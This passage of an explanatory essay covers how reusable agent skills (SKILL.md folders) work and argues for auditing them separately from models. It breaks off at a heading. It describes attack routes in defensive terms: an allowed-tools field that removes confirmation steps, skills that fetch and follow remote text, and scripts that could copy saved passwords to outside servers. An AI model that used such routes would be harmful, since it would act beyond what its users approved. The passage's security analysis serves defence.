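# Auditing reusable agent skills before release, separately from the models that run them

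## What an agent skill is and how an agent uses it

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents, that an AI agent opens when a task calls for it. A company might keep one skill for preparing invoices and another for checking code against its house rules. People reuse a skill across many tasks, and they often publish it so that strangers can install it with a single command. To audit a skill is to examine it against stated criteria and record a judgement, such as whether it is fit to release. The scope of an audit depends on what is in the folder and how an agent uses it.

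A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. A harness is software that runs the commands the model writes and adds the results to the text the model receives next. A language model that carries out tasks in this way, one action after another, is an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. One model can run in several harnesses and one harness can run several models, so experiments on agents usually report results for a configuration, meaning a particular model in a particular harness.

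The harness also finds and loads skills. A skill has an effect only once a compatible harness gives a model the skill's instructions and access to its files. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillsBench*, a set of tasks for comparing agents with and without skills, a skill is neither part of a model nor a tool that works by itself.

### The parts of a skill

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public document that defines the format, describes a skill as a directory in which only one file, SKILL.md, is required. That file opens with a short block of labelled fields, two of which, the name and the description, are mandatory. The name can be up to 64 characters long and must match the name of the directory. The description can be up to 1,024 characters long and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Authors may write the instructions that follow the block however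 they like, though the specification recommends step-by-step directions, sample inputs and outputs, and common edge cases.

Three optional folders can sit beside SKILL.md. One holds scripts (programs the agent can run), another holds reference documents for the agent to read, and the third, "assets", holds templates, images and data files. Authors can add any other files they want.

Optional fields cover details such as the licence and the software that the skill needs. An experimental field lists tools that the skill is pre-approved to use, though support for it varies between harnesses. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" and gave this field as an example. A reference program can check that a skill conforms to the format, but it covers only the opening block and the naming rules, so a folder with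 a broken script or wrong instructions can still pass as a valid skill.

Most skills are short. Li and colleagues downloaded about 767,000 of them and found that the median SKILL.md was roughly 1,200 tokens long (tokens are the words or pieces of words that models process). The median package, including all its files, was 7.2 kilobytes, but the largest exceeded 1.6 gigabytes. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined 83 skills for finding security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The median skill had three files. Reference folders appeared in 44 skills and script folders in only nine, so in that field, at least, skills are mostly prose.

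### How an agent loads a skill

A model's context window limits how much text it can consider at once. All text in the window costs money to process and competes for the model's attention. An agent with dozens of skills therefore does not read them all at the start.

When a session begins, the harness gives the model only the name and description of each installed skill, which take about 100 tokens per skill. If the user's request seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's instructions from disk, loading the whole SKILL.md file into the context. The specification advises authors to keep the instructions under 5,000 tokens and the file under 500 lines. If the instructions point to other files, the agent opens them only when it reaches a step that needs them.

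Scripts use even less of an agent's context, because the agent can run a program without reading it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a skill for PDF documents. The instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, which Anthropic's model Claude opens only when there is a form to fill in. The skill also includes a Python script that lists a form's fields. Claude can run it without loading the script or the PDF into its context, and the same PDF produces the same list every time.

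The 83 SKILL.md files that Gao and colleagues collected averaged 1,810 tokens, so loading them all in full would take about 150,000 tokens before any work began. Loading only their names and descriptions, at 100 tokens each, would take about 8,300.

The drawback of this saving is that the model chooses a skill without having seen its instructions. In *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) identify the quality of the descriptions as the main risk of the design, because a wrong or incomplete description can lead the agent to choose the wrong skill or miss the right one. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. Its good example lists the operations (extracting text and tables, filling in forms, merging files) and the kinds of request that should trigger the skill. Several harnesses also let users bypass the matching by typing a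 skill's name.

An agent may not open a skill even when its description is clear. Gao and colleagues installed their 83 skills in seven configurations, using harness versions current in late May 2026, and gave each configuration 40 tasks without telling it to use any skill. GPT-5.5 in Codex opened at least one skill in all 40 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a weaker model, opened none in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8 opened none in Claude Code. The skills' names and descriptions were identical in every configuration, so the difference came from the configuration. The two Codex results point to the model in particular.

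Li and colleagues reached the milder conclusion that finding the skill was usually not what held agents back. Each of their tasks came with a small set of skills chosen for it, whereas the agents in the other study had 83 skills on a single subject. This difference may explain much of the disagreement.

### An example: the monthly expense report

Suppose that someone in a company's finance department writes a skill for expense claims. The folder looks like this:

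```
monthly-expense-report/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── total_receipts.py
├── references/
│   └── travel-policy.md
└── assets/
    └── report-template.xlsx
```

And this is the SKILL.md file:

```
---
name: monthly-expense-report
description: Prepares a monthly expense report from a folder of
  receipts. Use when the user asks for an expense report, a
  reimbursement claim or a summary of business spending.
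---

1. If the user has not named a month, ask for it.
2. Run scripts/total_receipts.py on the receipts folder.
   It writes totals.csv, with one line per receipt.
3. If any receipt is for travel, read references/travel-policy.md
   and mark every item above the limit.
4. Fill in assets/report-template.xlsx and save it
   beside the receipts.
5. Show the user the total and the marked items.
   Do not send the report to anyone.
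```

An employee has this skill installed, along with skills for PDF files and slide decks, and types, "Can you do my October expenses? The receipts are in my Downloads folder." At this point the model has the names and descriptions of the three skills in its context, about 300 tokens in total. The request matches the expense skill's description, although the employee did not use the words "expense report", so the agent reads that skill's SKILL.md file.

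The employee has already named the month, so the agent skips step 1. It runs the script, which goes through 31 receipts, writes the file of totals and prints one line confirming that it has finished. Only that line, not the script's code, enters the context. The script has the same access to files and networks as the agent. Two of the receipts come from a business trip, so the agent opens the travel policy, finds a hotel limit of 150 euros a night and marks a bill for 180. It then fills in the template and saves it, shows the employee the total and the marked bill, and stops, as step 5 requires.

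If there had been no trip in October, the agent would not have opened the travel policy. A wrong limit in that file could go unnoticed for months, and a test run on a month without travel would not reveal it.

The description matters just as much. If it had been "Helps with finances", the agent might have ignored the skill and put the report together its own way. A description that is too broad, such as "Use for any question about money", could lead the agent to apply the five steps to a request for a sales forecast, where they make no sense.

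The harness does not enforce the steps either. They are text in the model's context, and a model can skip or misread them. Li and colleagues saw some agents acknowledge a skill's contents and then carry on without using them. The author can determine in advance only how the script behaves, and the agent still has to run it.

### Where the format came from

Jiang and colleagues trace the idea of storing procedures for reuse to computer models of human thought such as ACT-R and Soar, which treated know-how as a separate kind of memory decades ago, and to research on reusable sub-behaviours in reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. Voyager, a 2023 system that played the video game Minecraft, is an early example among agents built on language models. It wrote small programs for tasks in the game, tried them out, saved the ones that worked and later looked them up by their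 descriptions. Voyager wrote and tested the skills it used, whereas someone who downloads a skill today usually relies on a stranger's work, and the skill format doesn't require testing.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on libraries of this kind that change over time. Two were from 2023, 19 from 2025, and 103 from the first five months of 2026. The papers used the word "skill" for at least six different things, including pieces of code, lessons in plain language and small trained additions to a model. Registries, the public or internal catalogues from which people install skills, mainly offer SKILL.md packages.

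Anthropic introduced that package for its own products on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December, so that the same folder could work in other companies' software. According to an Anthropic product manager in VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches enterprise Agent Skills and opens the standard*, Microsoft had by then adopted it in its code editor, VS Code, and in GitHub, its code-hosting site. Willison noted that OpenAI was missing from the list of adopters, then added on 20 December that skills had appeared in OpenAI's Codex documentation. Google's Antigravity harness also supports skills.

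The format has since spread beyond programmers. In August 2026 the data company Snowflake (2026) released a preview in which business users can create a skill by describing it in a chat. The skill runs when a user calls it by name or when a conversation matches it.

### How many skills there are

The best-known public catalogue is skills.sh, which the web-hosting company Vercel (2026) launched in the week of 16 to 23 January 2026. According to Vercel's *Skills Night*, it began when one engineer, Shu Ding, spent a weekend writing down everything he knew about React, a library for building web pages. A colleague then wrote a command that installs a skill in every major coding agent at once. Anyone can publish a skill by putting it in their own GitHub repository, and it appears on the site once people install it. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* therefore describes the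 site as "a leaderboard, not a registry", though people also use it to find and install skills.

The number of skills grew from over 90,000 in early 2026 to more than 1.55 million by September, according to Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *SWE-Skills-Bench*. Gao and colleagues recorded 91,000 in April, and Vercel's *The skills.sh API is now available* put the number at more than 600,000 in June.

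Some of the half a million skills that skills.sh added in those few weeks may have existed already. In a snapshot from the spring, Li and colleagues had already gathered 2,014,000 skills from GitHub, marketplaces and partner companies, up from 37,000 in January. Some skills are also generated automatically. The documentation company Mintlify, for example, creates one for every site it hosts.

All these totals include duplicates. Li and colleagues removed repeated entries within each source but not between sources, so a skill listed on two marketplaces counts twice. The front page of skills.sh has shown collections named "superpowers" from six different accounts. Gao and colleagues measured the overlap for their own subject, starting with 155 suitable skills from marketplaces, GitHub collections and a research benchmark. Removing repeated web addresses left 131, and removing packages with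 identical contents left 120. They then compared the rest by hand and discarded those that differed only in details such as a version number or date, which left 83. Nearly half of the 155 were copies or near-copies, though the proportion may differ for other subjects. No comparable check exists for the 1.55 million.

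## How a skill differs from a one-off prompt, a tool and a trained model

Many skills contain only what a user could have typed into a chat. Anthropic's *Skills explained* (2025) recommends them to people who keep typing the same prompt, such as someone who often asks for a code review against the same list of security flaws. The wording can stay the same when the prompt becomes a skill, but the model then usually decides when to apply it, and people who have never seen it may come to depend on it.

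Prompt templates, tools, retrieval and fine-tuning can also change what an agent does. A prompt template is saved text that a person or program inserts into a conversation. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a web search. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the context. Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The table extends comparisons by Jiang and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Anthropic.

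| | Who writes it | Who decides when it applies | How long it lasts | Does it contain code? | Does it have versions? | Whose permissions it uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed prompt | The user | The user | One conversation | No runnable files | No | The agent's |
| Saved prompt template | The user, a colleague or a developer | Whoever selects or inserts it | Until someone deletes it | Usually not | Only if its owner keeps them | The agent's |
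| Tool | A software developer | The model, within the harness's rules | While it stays connected | Yes | Usually | Its own account, if it has one; otherwise the agent's |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone whose text is in the collection | A search program | In the collection until someone removes them | Nothing for the agent to run | Depends on the collection | The search program's |
| Fine-tuned model | A developer, through training examples | Nobody: the training can affect any answer | Until someone replaces the model | No, only changed weights | Yes, as releases of the model | The agent's |
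| Skill | Anyone, including a stranger or an agent | Usually the model, sometimes the user | Until someone removes it | Sometimes | Sometimes | The agent's, sometimes with tools approved in advance |

### Tools, documents and trained models

The expense skill described earlier could work alongside a tool that submits claims to the company's accounting system. Agents often reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting them to outside systems. An MCP server can require a login and refuse a claim that the employee has no right to submit. A skill can't do either, because it is a folder of instructions. OpenAI assigns data, authentication, authorisation and actions to the server. The skill supplies the workflow, which covers when to call the tools, in what order, and what to do with incomplete results.

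Tools are also easier to test, because a tester can give a tool a fixed input and compare the output with the expected one. For a skill, Jiang and colleagues list the correctness and safety of the outcome as what to verify, and both depend on everything the agent does along the way.

Retrieved documents mostly supply facts. A skill mainly supplies a procedure, though its reference files can hold facts too.

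Fine-tuning can teach a model a procedure, but a reviewer cannot read that procedure in the weights. A skill stores its procedure in files and leaves the weights unchanged, so a reviewer can read the files, correct a line or delete the whole folder. Li and colleagues add that the same files work with different models. Someone can therefore use a skill in a configuration its author never tried.

### What changes for review when a prompt becomes a skill

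A user who types a prompt knows what is in it, but one who installs a skill may see only its name and description. Nesbitt, in an essay on the security of skill registries, notes that installing a skill can run commands "on behalf of a manifest the user never read". Someone else therefore has to review the skill, and should read every file, including those the agent opens only for certain tasks. OpenAI, in its developer documentation *Skills*, assigns this review to the developer who builds a skill into a product, and advises against letting consumers choose freely from an open catalogue.

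A mistake in a typed prompt affects one task, and the user can correct it in the next message, but a mistake in a skill can recur whenever an agent loads the skill. Suppose 400 employees each use the expense skill for one report a month, and a quarter of the reports include travel. A wrong hotel limit would affect 100 reports a month, and each employee would see only their own. If they all typed their own instructions, some would get the limit wrong, but they would not all make the same mistake. The benefit of a single careful review therefore grows with the number of users.

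The user decides when to send a typed prompt, but the model usually decides when to use a skill. A reviewer therefore has to test requests that should not trigger the skill as well as requests that should. Claude Code has a setting that prevents the model from starting a skill on its own, and Anthropic recommends it for actions such as deploying software or sending messages. The setting is not part of the shared standard, so the same skill may lose this protection in another harness.

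The model may also give a stranger's instructions in a skill the same weight as the user's own. OpenAI's platform gives skill instructions the same priority as other instructions from the user. Nesbitt describes them as joining the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. According to Google's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for its Gemini CLI harness, the instructions enter the conversation and the model is told to prioritise them "within reason". The exact priority varies, but in each case the model receives the text as something to follow. A reviewer should therefore check every sentence for instructions the user would not be willing to give.

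A skill's instructions can also outlast the task, as in Claude Code, where they stay in the conversation after the agent has finished with the skill. When a long conversation fills the context window, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, then restores up to the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill, within a total of 25,000. An instruction to round every amount to the nearest euro could be harmless in an expense report but affect an invoice later in the same session, and a test that ended with the expense report would miss this.

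### Permission inheritance

A skill has no access of its own. The operating system limits what the agent's process can do, and the harness determines which tools the agent can use and when it must ask for permission. An agent following a skill can do anything those limits allow. Nesbitt points out that if a user has approved shell commands (commands typed to the operating system), file edits and network access for a session, every installed skill inherits all three. GitHub warns that a shell command can do anything the user's account can do, including deleting files and making network requests.

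The expense skill needs to read one folder, run one script and save one spreadsheet. If its script also copied the user's saved passwords to an outside server, nothing in the skill format would stop it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) compares an agent in this position to a "confused deputy", the computer security term for a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority.

Even a skill written in good faith can lead an agent to do more than the user wanted. *SkillScope* (2026) builds on the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its job requires. The paper counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorize it or the task does not need it. Sending an expense report to the accounting system is appropriate when an employee asks to submit their expenses, but not when they only want to know the total. An auditor therefore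 has to judge a skill's actions in the context of particular requests.

Harnesses often ask the user to confirm a risky action, but a skill's author can remove that step by listing tools in the experimental allowed-tools field, which pre-approves them. In GitHub's example, an image-conversion skill lists "shell" in this field, which lets the agent run terminal commands without asking. GitHub warns users to pre-approve shell access only after reviewing the skill and all its scripts, because an attacker could otherwise run any command on their machine.

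In Claude Code, the tools listed in this field need no confirmation until the user sends another message. Every other tool remains available under the usual rules, although the field's name suggests a limit on what the agent can use. A separate field removes tools. Confirmation is partly a check on the skill's author, but the author can turn it off for the listed tools, and *Beyond Maliciousness* notes that this approval carries over to every repository that installs the skill.

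According to Nesbitt, the only safeguard for skills stored in a project is usually a dialog that asks users whether they trust the project folder, and it is weak because people click through it by reflex. As of October 2026, Claude Code accepts the approvals in a project skill's allowed-tools field even if the user has never marked the folder as trusted, so Anthropic tells users to review the field first. Organisations can make Claude Code ignore the field. Other harnesses treat it as advice or do not read it, so an auditor needs to know which harness will run the skill.

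Gemini CLI has a more cautious design. According to Google's *Managing Agent Skills*, the user must confirm the source when installing a skill from a remote address and approve each activation of a skill. The activation request shows the skill's name, its purpose and the folder the agent will be able to read. The user can refuse, but may approve a skill without knowing what its instructions contain.

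*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes that each skill come with a list of the capabilities it may require. Rules then allow an action, deny it or require confirmation, and can add conditions, such as restricting file access to the working folder. But writing an accurate list is difficult. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, AuthBench, in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included unnecessary ones. Even an accurate list cannot by itself limit what a running script does.

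Liu (2026), in *Contractual Skills*, suggests giving permissions and points for human approval their own sections in SKILL.md so that reviewers can find them, but leaves enforcement to the software that controls the tools. In 192 test runs with eight models and simulated tools, skills usually reduced attempts to use high-risk tools, but the effect varied between models. An audit should therefore record what access the agent had during testing. A skill that is harmless in an isolated environment without a network connection could still do harm on a laptop where the user has approved everything.

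### Hard cases

Some packages and files are difficult to classify, and the need for an audit does not always follow the definition.

The Agent Skills specification accepts a skill that is only text, but Jiang and colleagues define a skill more strictly, as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that selects the next action from what the agent has observed, T is the condition for stopping, which the specification does not require, and R is the interface through which an agent or program can call the skill. They argue that a prompt template can be part of π but is not a skill, because it lacks the other three parts. In the expense skill, the description serves as C, the steps and script as π, and the final step as T, while the name supplies only part of R.

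A skill without scripts still needs an audit if anyone other than its author will use it, because its text can direct the agent to run any command that the session permits. Claude Code can even run commands written in SKILL.md before the model has read the file. When a command is marked with a special notation that starts with an exclamation mark, the harness runs it and replaces it with its output. The harness checks the user's permission rules first but does not ask for confirmation, and the same file can approve the command through allowed-tools unless the user's rules forbid the command or require the harness to ask first. Administrators can disable these commands for most skills. Claude Code also does not run them on a user's own machine when the skill comes from the user's claude.ai account.

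Many harnesses load a **project instruction file**, such as CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md or AGENTS.md, in every session within a project. This file is not a skill, because nobody has to select it for a task. However, Anthropic advises users to turn a section of CLAUDE.md into a skill once that section has grown from a fact into a procedure. An error in the file can affect every task in the project, so every change to it needs review. A team's usual code review may be enough for a file it writes for its own project, but a file from a stranger's repository should get the same scrutiny as a stranger's skill.

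A skill that an agent writes and uses once is more like a plan than a package for release. Its quality is doubtful. In tests by Li and colleagues, three configurations that wrote their own skills had pass rates 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than when they worked without any. In some runs the agent never found the skills it had written, and in others the skills contained errors stated confidently. But if the agent discards the skill after the task, there is nothing to audit before release, and it is more useful for the user to check the agent's actions and results.

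An agent can write a skill and save it for other agents to use. Claude Code has a command that works out how to start a project's software, records the steps as a skill and commits it to the repository. Another built-in skill, which checks that an application works, can save its own recipe in the same way. If that recipe is at the top level of the repository, Claude Code normally instructs later sessions to run it before they commit changes, except changes to documents or tests. An audit should therefore happen before the first shared commit, even though a person may not have written any of the skill.

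Suppose a SKILL.md file contains only an instruction to fetch a certain web page and follow what it says. The folder is a valid skill, but an audit of the folder would cover only the link. As Nesbitt observes, whoever controls the address can put text into the agent's prompt, and a scan at publication would not include that text. The owner can also change the text after a review. The audit therefore needs to cover the remote text and who controls it. The safest remedy is to copy the instructions into the package. The risk is smaller if a company's skill links to a travel policy on the company's own internal site, because the same organisation controls the skill and the page.

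### The objection that a skill is only a prompt in a folder

Willison (2025), in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, reports the complaint that skills are so simple they are hardly a feature. People had long put extra instructions in a text file and told an agent to read it. An AGENTS.md file could already tell an agent to read PDF.md before creating a PDF. Willison considers the simplicity an advantage and notes that a user can direct an agent to a skill folder even if its harness doesn't support skills.

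Claude Code's history supports the critics. Anthropic used to offer saved prompts there as a separate feature, called custom commands, but has since merged them into skills. A text file named deploy.md in the old commands folder now creates the same command as a skill named "deploy".

As the critics argue, reuse and distribution create most of the need for an audit. A company that audits every SKILL.md file but ignores its shared prompt templates would miss the same kinds of error in the templates. But the SKILL.md format also gives text powers it would not have in a chat message. For example, the line "allowed-tools: shell" at the top of a SKILL.md file can remove a confirmation step.

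The amount of review should depend on how people use a skill. OpenAI advises developers not to create a skill for a one-off task. Liu thinks informal text may be enough for a team with only a few skills, but that a company with skills across many departments needs to be able to inspect and test them. Someone who writes a text-only skill for personal use already knows what is in it. If they publish it, other people will install it without that knowledge, and some of their agents will have access that the author's agent never had.

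## The argument for auditing skills separately from models

Developers test leading models extensively before release, so a company might reasonably ask why it should also audit skills. The argument for doing so has five premises, and each depends on a different kind of evidence.

1. A skill changes what an agent does. Testers can check this by giving the same agent the same task with and without the skill.
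2. Nobody can read that change off the model's scores. Checking this takes the same comparison across several models and tasks. If models with similar scores always gained about the same amount from a skill, the premise would be false.
3. Some faults lie in the package itself. A reviewer can point to the file and the line, and a test run can show whether the fault affects the result.
4. People other than the model's developer write, publish and alter skills, and they do so on their own schedules. Release dates, version histories and the rules of registries are enough to settle this.
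5. An audit before release finds enough of these faults to be worth its cost. This takes detection rates, counts of false alarms and the price of a review.

Even if skills have faults that model tests miss, auditing them may not be worthwhile, because monitoring agents while they work and blocking harmful actions might be cheaper. The argument for audits therefore also has to show that they cost less than monitoring, which is the hardest premise to establish.

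Let p be the probability that a skill has a serious fault, d the probability that an audit finds it, L the loss it would otherwise cause, and c the cost of the audit, including delays to sound skills. On average, the audit pays for itself if p × d × L is greater than c. As an invented example, suppose the expense skill has 400 users and a wrong hotel limit that costs the company 30 euros on each of 100 travel claims a month, or 36,000 euros a year. If 5% of such skills had a fault of this size and audits found 60% of them, an audit would save 1,080 euros on average in the first year, enough to justify spending 500 euros on it. With only ten users filing claims at the same rate, the expected saving would be 27 euros. The argument for an audit is therefore much stronger for a widely used skill than for one that a few colleagues share.

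The evidence that skills change results comes from benchmarks designed to measure their effect. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews these benchmarks, which keep the agent and its tools fixed and vary only whether the skill is present. The gains differ widely between fields, and a model's ordinary scores cannot reveal them because they come from runs without the skill. The paper also warns that when a method trains an agent and improves its skills at the same time, an increase in completed tasks may come from better skills or from a better model.

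A skill may contain dozens of short instructions, and even one can alter an agent's work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's pre-release tests, gives an example from FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks. FrontierCode fails any solution that changes files outside the task, and Fable 5.1 made more of these changes when it was set to work harder. Adding an instruction to be brief reduced them. Anthropic published the scores from the test without that instruction.

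### Different authors and different schedules

An employee in the finance department wrote the expense skill. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google developed the model that runs it, and none of them has seen the skill. These developers also could not test every public skill. Running one task with and without each of the 1.55 million skills listed on skills.sh would take 3.1 million runs, and the developer would have to repeat them for its next model. Those runs would still leave out companies' private skills and any skills published later.

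Models change quickly. The expense skill could have stayed exactly the same while Anthropic introduced three models in 108 days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, and the one for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 9 November as the release date for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the score on AutomationBench, a set of simulated business workflows, rose from 31.4% for Fable 5.1 to 51.4% for Fable 5.2.

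A skill can become worse without being edited if the model running it changes. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes guidance given to Fable 5 users at its release that skills developed for earlier models were often "too prescriptive". The guidance recommended reviewing these skills and updating or removing them if the model did better by default. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* also covers instructions written for earlier models. Detailed steps that helped a weaker model can hold back a stronger one, and the skill's author may not be following model releases.

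Skills also change while the model stays the same. Most people distribute them through git, and users often install whatever the author's main branch contains at the time, so an author can change what every later user receives with one upload. Many harnesses update installed skills automatically, sometimes without asking the user again when the new version needs an additional password or access key. Some registries let an author transfer a skill to a new owner, whose changes then reach the existing users. If a skill installs other software, that software's developers can also change how the skill behaves.

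This premise is weakest when one organisation controls both the skill and the model. Anthropic can test its own PDF skill with each new Claude model before releasing either. A company that writes its own skills and stays on one version of a model can also control when each changes. But it has to do the testing itself, because the model's developer has never seen its skills.

### What a laboratory tests before releasing a model

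The September system card covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic and outside testers ran the model in many harnesses, including these:

| Test | Harness | Tools and setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 122 harmful or permitted security requests, ten runs each | Claude Code | Claude Code's standard tools |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: 66 command-line tasks | Claude Code in "bare" mode | A shell and tools for reading and editing files |
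| Toolathlon Verified: 108 office, commerce and web tasks | Anthropic's internal harness | More than 600 tools in 32 applications |
| ProgramBench: 166 programs to rebuild | mini-swe-agent | No internet access or decompilation tools |
| CursorBench: coding tasks based on real use | The coding company Cursor's own harness | The same harness that Cursor's product uses |
| 110 browser tasks with hidden hostile instructions | Claude Cowork, Anthropic's harness for office work | A web browser |

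The tests cover a broad range of harnesses and tools, but neither the agentic safety section nor the capabilities section reports a test with a third-party skill. Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as lying and evading oversight, used a variety of harnesses and system prompts but focused on the model itself rather than on products such as Claude Code.

Bare mode goes further. According to Anthropic's documentation, it starts Claude Code without skills, plugins, MCP servers or the project's CLAUDE.md file. Skills load only from a folder that the user adds, and the system card mentions no such folder. Leaving skills out makes sense when comparing models, because a good skill could raise one model's score without the model being any better. But the score then describes a setup that few users of skills have.

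A model's score can depend heavily on the setup around it. The OfficeQA Pro benchmark has 133 questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic gave it the documents as extracted text. Fable 5 scored 57.9% when Databricks, which created the benchmark, gave it the same kind of documents as images. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards, which may explain part of the gap. Anthropic calls these scores "highly sensitive to the evaluation harness". A skill that tells an agent how to read documents could plausibly raise or lower its score by a similar amount.

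A model's resistance to prompt injection also gives little reassurance about a harmful skill. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent handles during a task, such as an email it has to summarise. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. That test measures whether the agent ignores instructions in material it should treat as data, whereas a harness presents the text of a skill as instructions to follow.

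### A separate layer of evaluation

Medicine already has several kinds of test for AI, so it is a good place to see what an audit of skills would add. Hou, Lao and colleagues developed an audit for skills used in medical research and tried it on 75 of them (*MedSkillAudit*, April 2026). They describe the audit as "a distinct layer of the evaluation stack" and contrast it with three existing approaches.

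Medical exam benchmarks test a model on questions from exams such as the USMLE, the licensing exam for doctors in the United States. A high score shows that the model can answer standard questions, but not whether a particular skill is safe to reuse or gives reproducible results, since the benchmarks do not use the skill.

Simulated clinical tasks, such as those in MedAgentBench, are closer to real work, and testers judge what an agent achieves in them. Hou and colleagues object that this measures the behaviour of the whole agent. If the agent fails, testers cannot tell from the result alone whether to correct a skill, change the model or repair the harness. Even when the agent succeeds, a skill it used could contain an invented citation that the task did not need.

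General code-checking tools examine files, but against software engineering standards. They can more easily detect a program that crashes than one that runs smoothly but applies the wrong statistical method.

Hou and colleagues audit the skill itself to judge whether it is ready for release. Their criteria include scientific integrity, sound methods and limits on medical advice, so a skill that invents sample sizes fails even if its output is fluent.

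The audit layer is only partly separate from the model. It judges something different from a model audit, and different people can correct the faults it finds, but it still needs a model to run. Sixty per cent of a skill's score comes from its outputs on three, five or seven test inputs, and a model has to interpret the skill to produce those outputs. A separate layer also does not guarantee a reliable verdict, since the two expert reviewers disagreed about the release decision for 48 of the 75 skills.

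### The comparison with software packages

Software developers have long had to make a similar separation. A package is code that other programs can use, often installed from a public registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Microsoft tests Windows and Apple tests macOS, but their tests do not show whether a package calculates interest correctly or steals passwords. A careful company therefore reviews the package even if it trusts the operating system.

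A skill relates to a model much as a software package relates to the application that uses it. A stranger can publish a skill, it works with the user's permissions, and its author can change it without telling the model's developer. A single skill may also tell the agent to install packages from npm, PyPI and other registries, so its reviewer has to consider those packages too.

The comparison fails because a skill's instructions are in natural language, and a model has to interpret them. A computer executes a package's code according to the fixed rules of a programming language. The expense skill tells the agent to "mark every item above the limit". If the limit is 150 euros a night and a hotel charges 145 euros plus 12 euros in city tax, a program would have to specify whether to include the tax. The skill doesn't specify this, so one model may mark the bill and another may not, and both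 would be following the instruction.

Tests of skills are harder to interpret than tests of packages because an agent can read the same skill twice and act differently. A package that adds up a list of receipts correctly will normally do so again with the same list, but one successful run of a skill is weak evidence. The result may also not hold for a new model. Developers of operating systems try to keep old programs working as before, whereas Anthropic tells users that Fable 5.2 behaves differently from earlier models in several ways.

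Package managers use checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, to confirm that a file has not changed since someone approved it. A checksum can do the same for a SKILL.md file, but it cannot confirm that a new model will interpret the file as the old one did. Security teams also use checksums to recognise known malicious files, but an attacker can reword a harmful instruction in a skill, which changes the checksum while the effect on the agent stays the same.

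Skills can also affect each other in ways that most packages do not. A package usually does nothing unless a program calls it, but the description of an unwanted installed skill can still lead the agent away from the right one.

The comparison with packages is good support for reviewing skills separately from models, but not for reviewing them like packages, by inspecting the files and running each test once.

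### The objection that code review already covers skills

Many teams keep skills in the same repository as their code, where a colleague has to read every change before the team accepts it. An engineer could argue that this review is already an audit and that a second process would only add paperwork.

Code review catches many faults. In the study by Hou and colleagues, the experts rejected a skill for checking how far the results of a meta-analysis depend on the studies included. Its instructions listed functions that the agent could call, but anyone who opened its scripts folder would have seen that it was empty. The experts also rejected a skill for identifying which biological processes a set of genes is involved in. It called a function incorrectly, which a programmer could find by running the script. In the expense skill, a reviewer could spot a loop that leaves out the last receipt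 or a line that sends receipts to an unknown server.

The gene skill had a second fault, a species mismatch in its gene information. Code that looks up mouse genes in a human database can run without an error and print a convincing table. A reviewer who knows the programming language but not the biology could easily approve it.

A third rejected skill, meant to forecast trends in research funding, returned made-up data as if it had come from a real outside service. Programmers often use made-up data in tests, so a reviewer might see nothing unusual in the file. An automated test would also pass if it only checked whether the script returned numbers. To catch the fault, the reviewer has to ask where the numbers come from and what the agent will tell the user about them.

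Some skills contain no code to review. In the medical study, 22 of the 75 skills consisted only of instructions, including 12 of the 15 for designing research protocols. A colleague can still read the instructions, but the usual code review tools, such as automated tests and programs that flag common coding errors, do not show what an agent will do with them. A program that checks for coding errors would not flag an overly broad description like "Use for any question about money".

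Third-party skills may also bypass the team's review. An employee can install one with a single command, without adding it to the team's repository or asking a colleague to look at it.

The engineer is right, however, that a team doesn't need a second process to audit its skills. It could extend its code review by asking reviewers to read the instructions as carefully as the scripts, bringing in someone who knows the subject, running the skill with an agent several times, and sending third-party skills through the same steps.

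## Measuring what a skill adds to an agent's performance

Running a skill several times shows whether an agent can do the job with the skill installed, but not whether the skill helped. As *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) points out, the agent might have solved the same task anyway. If an agent with the expense skill prepares 18 correct reports out of 20, it might have prepared 12, 18, or even 19 without the skill.

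Han and colleagues explain that a single score combines the model's ability, the harness's behaviour, the task's difficulty and the skill's contribution. The expense skill's score could rise because the company switched to a stronger model, or because October had fewer receipts than September.

### Paired trials

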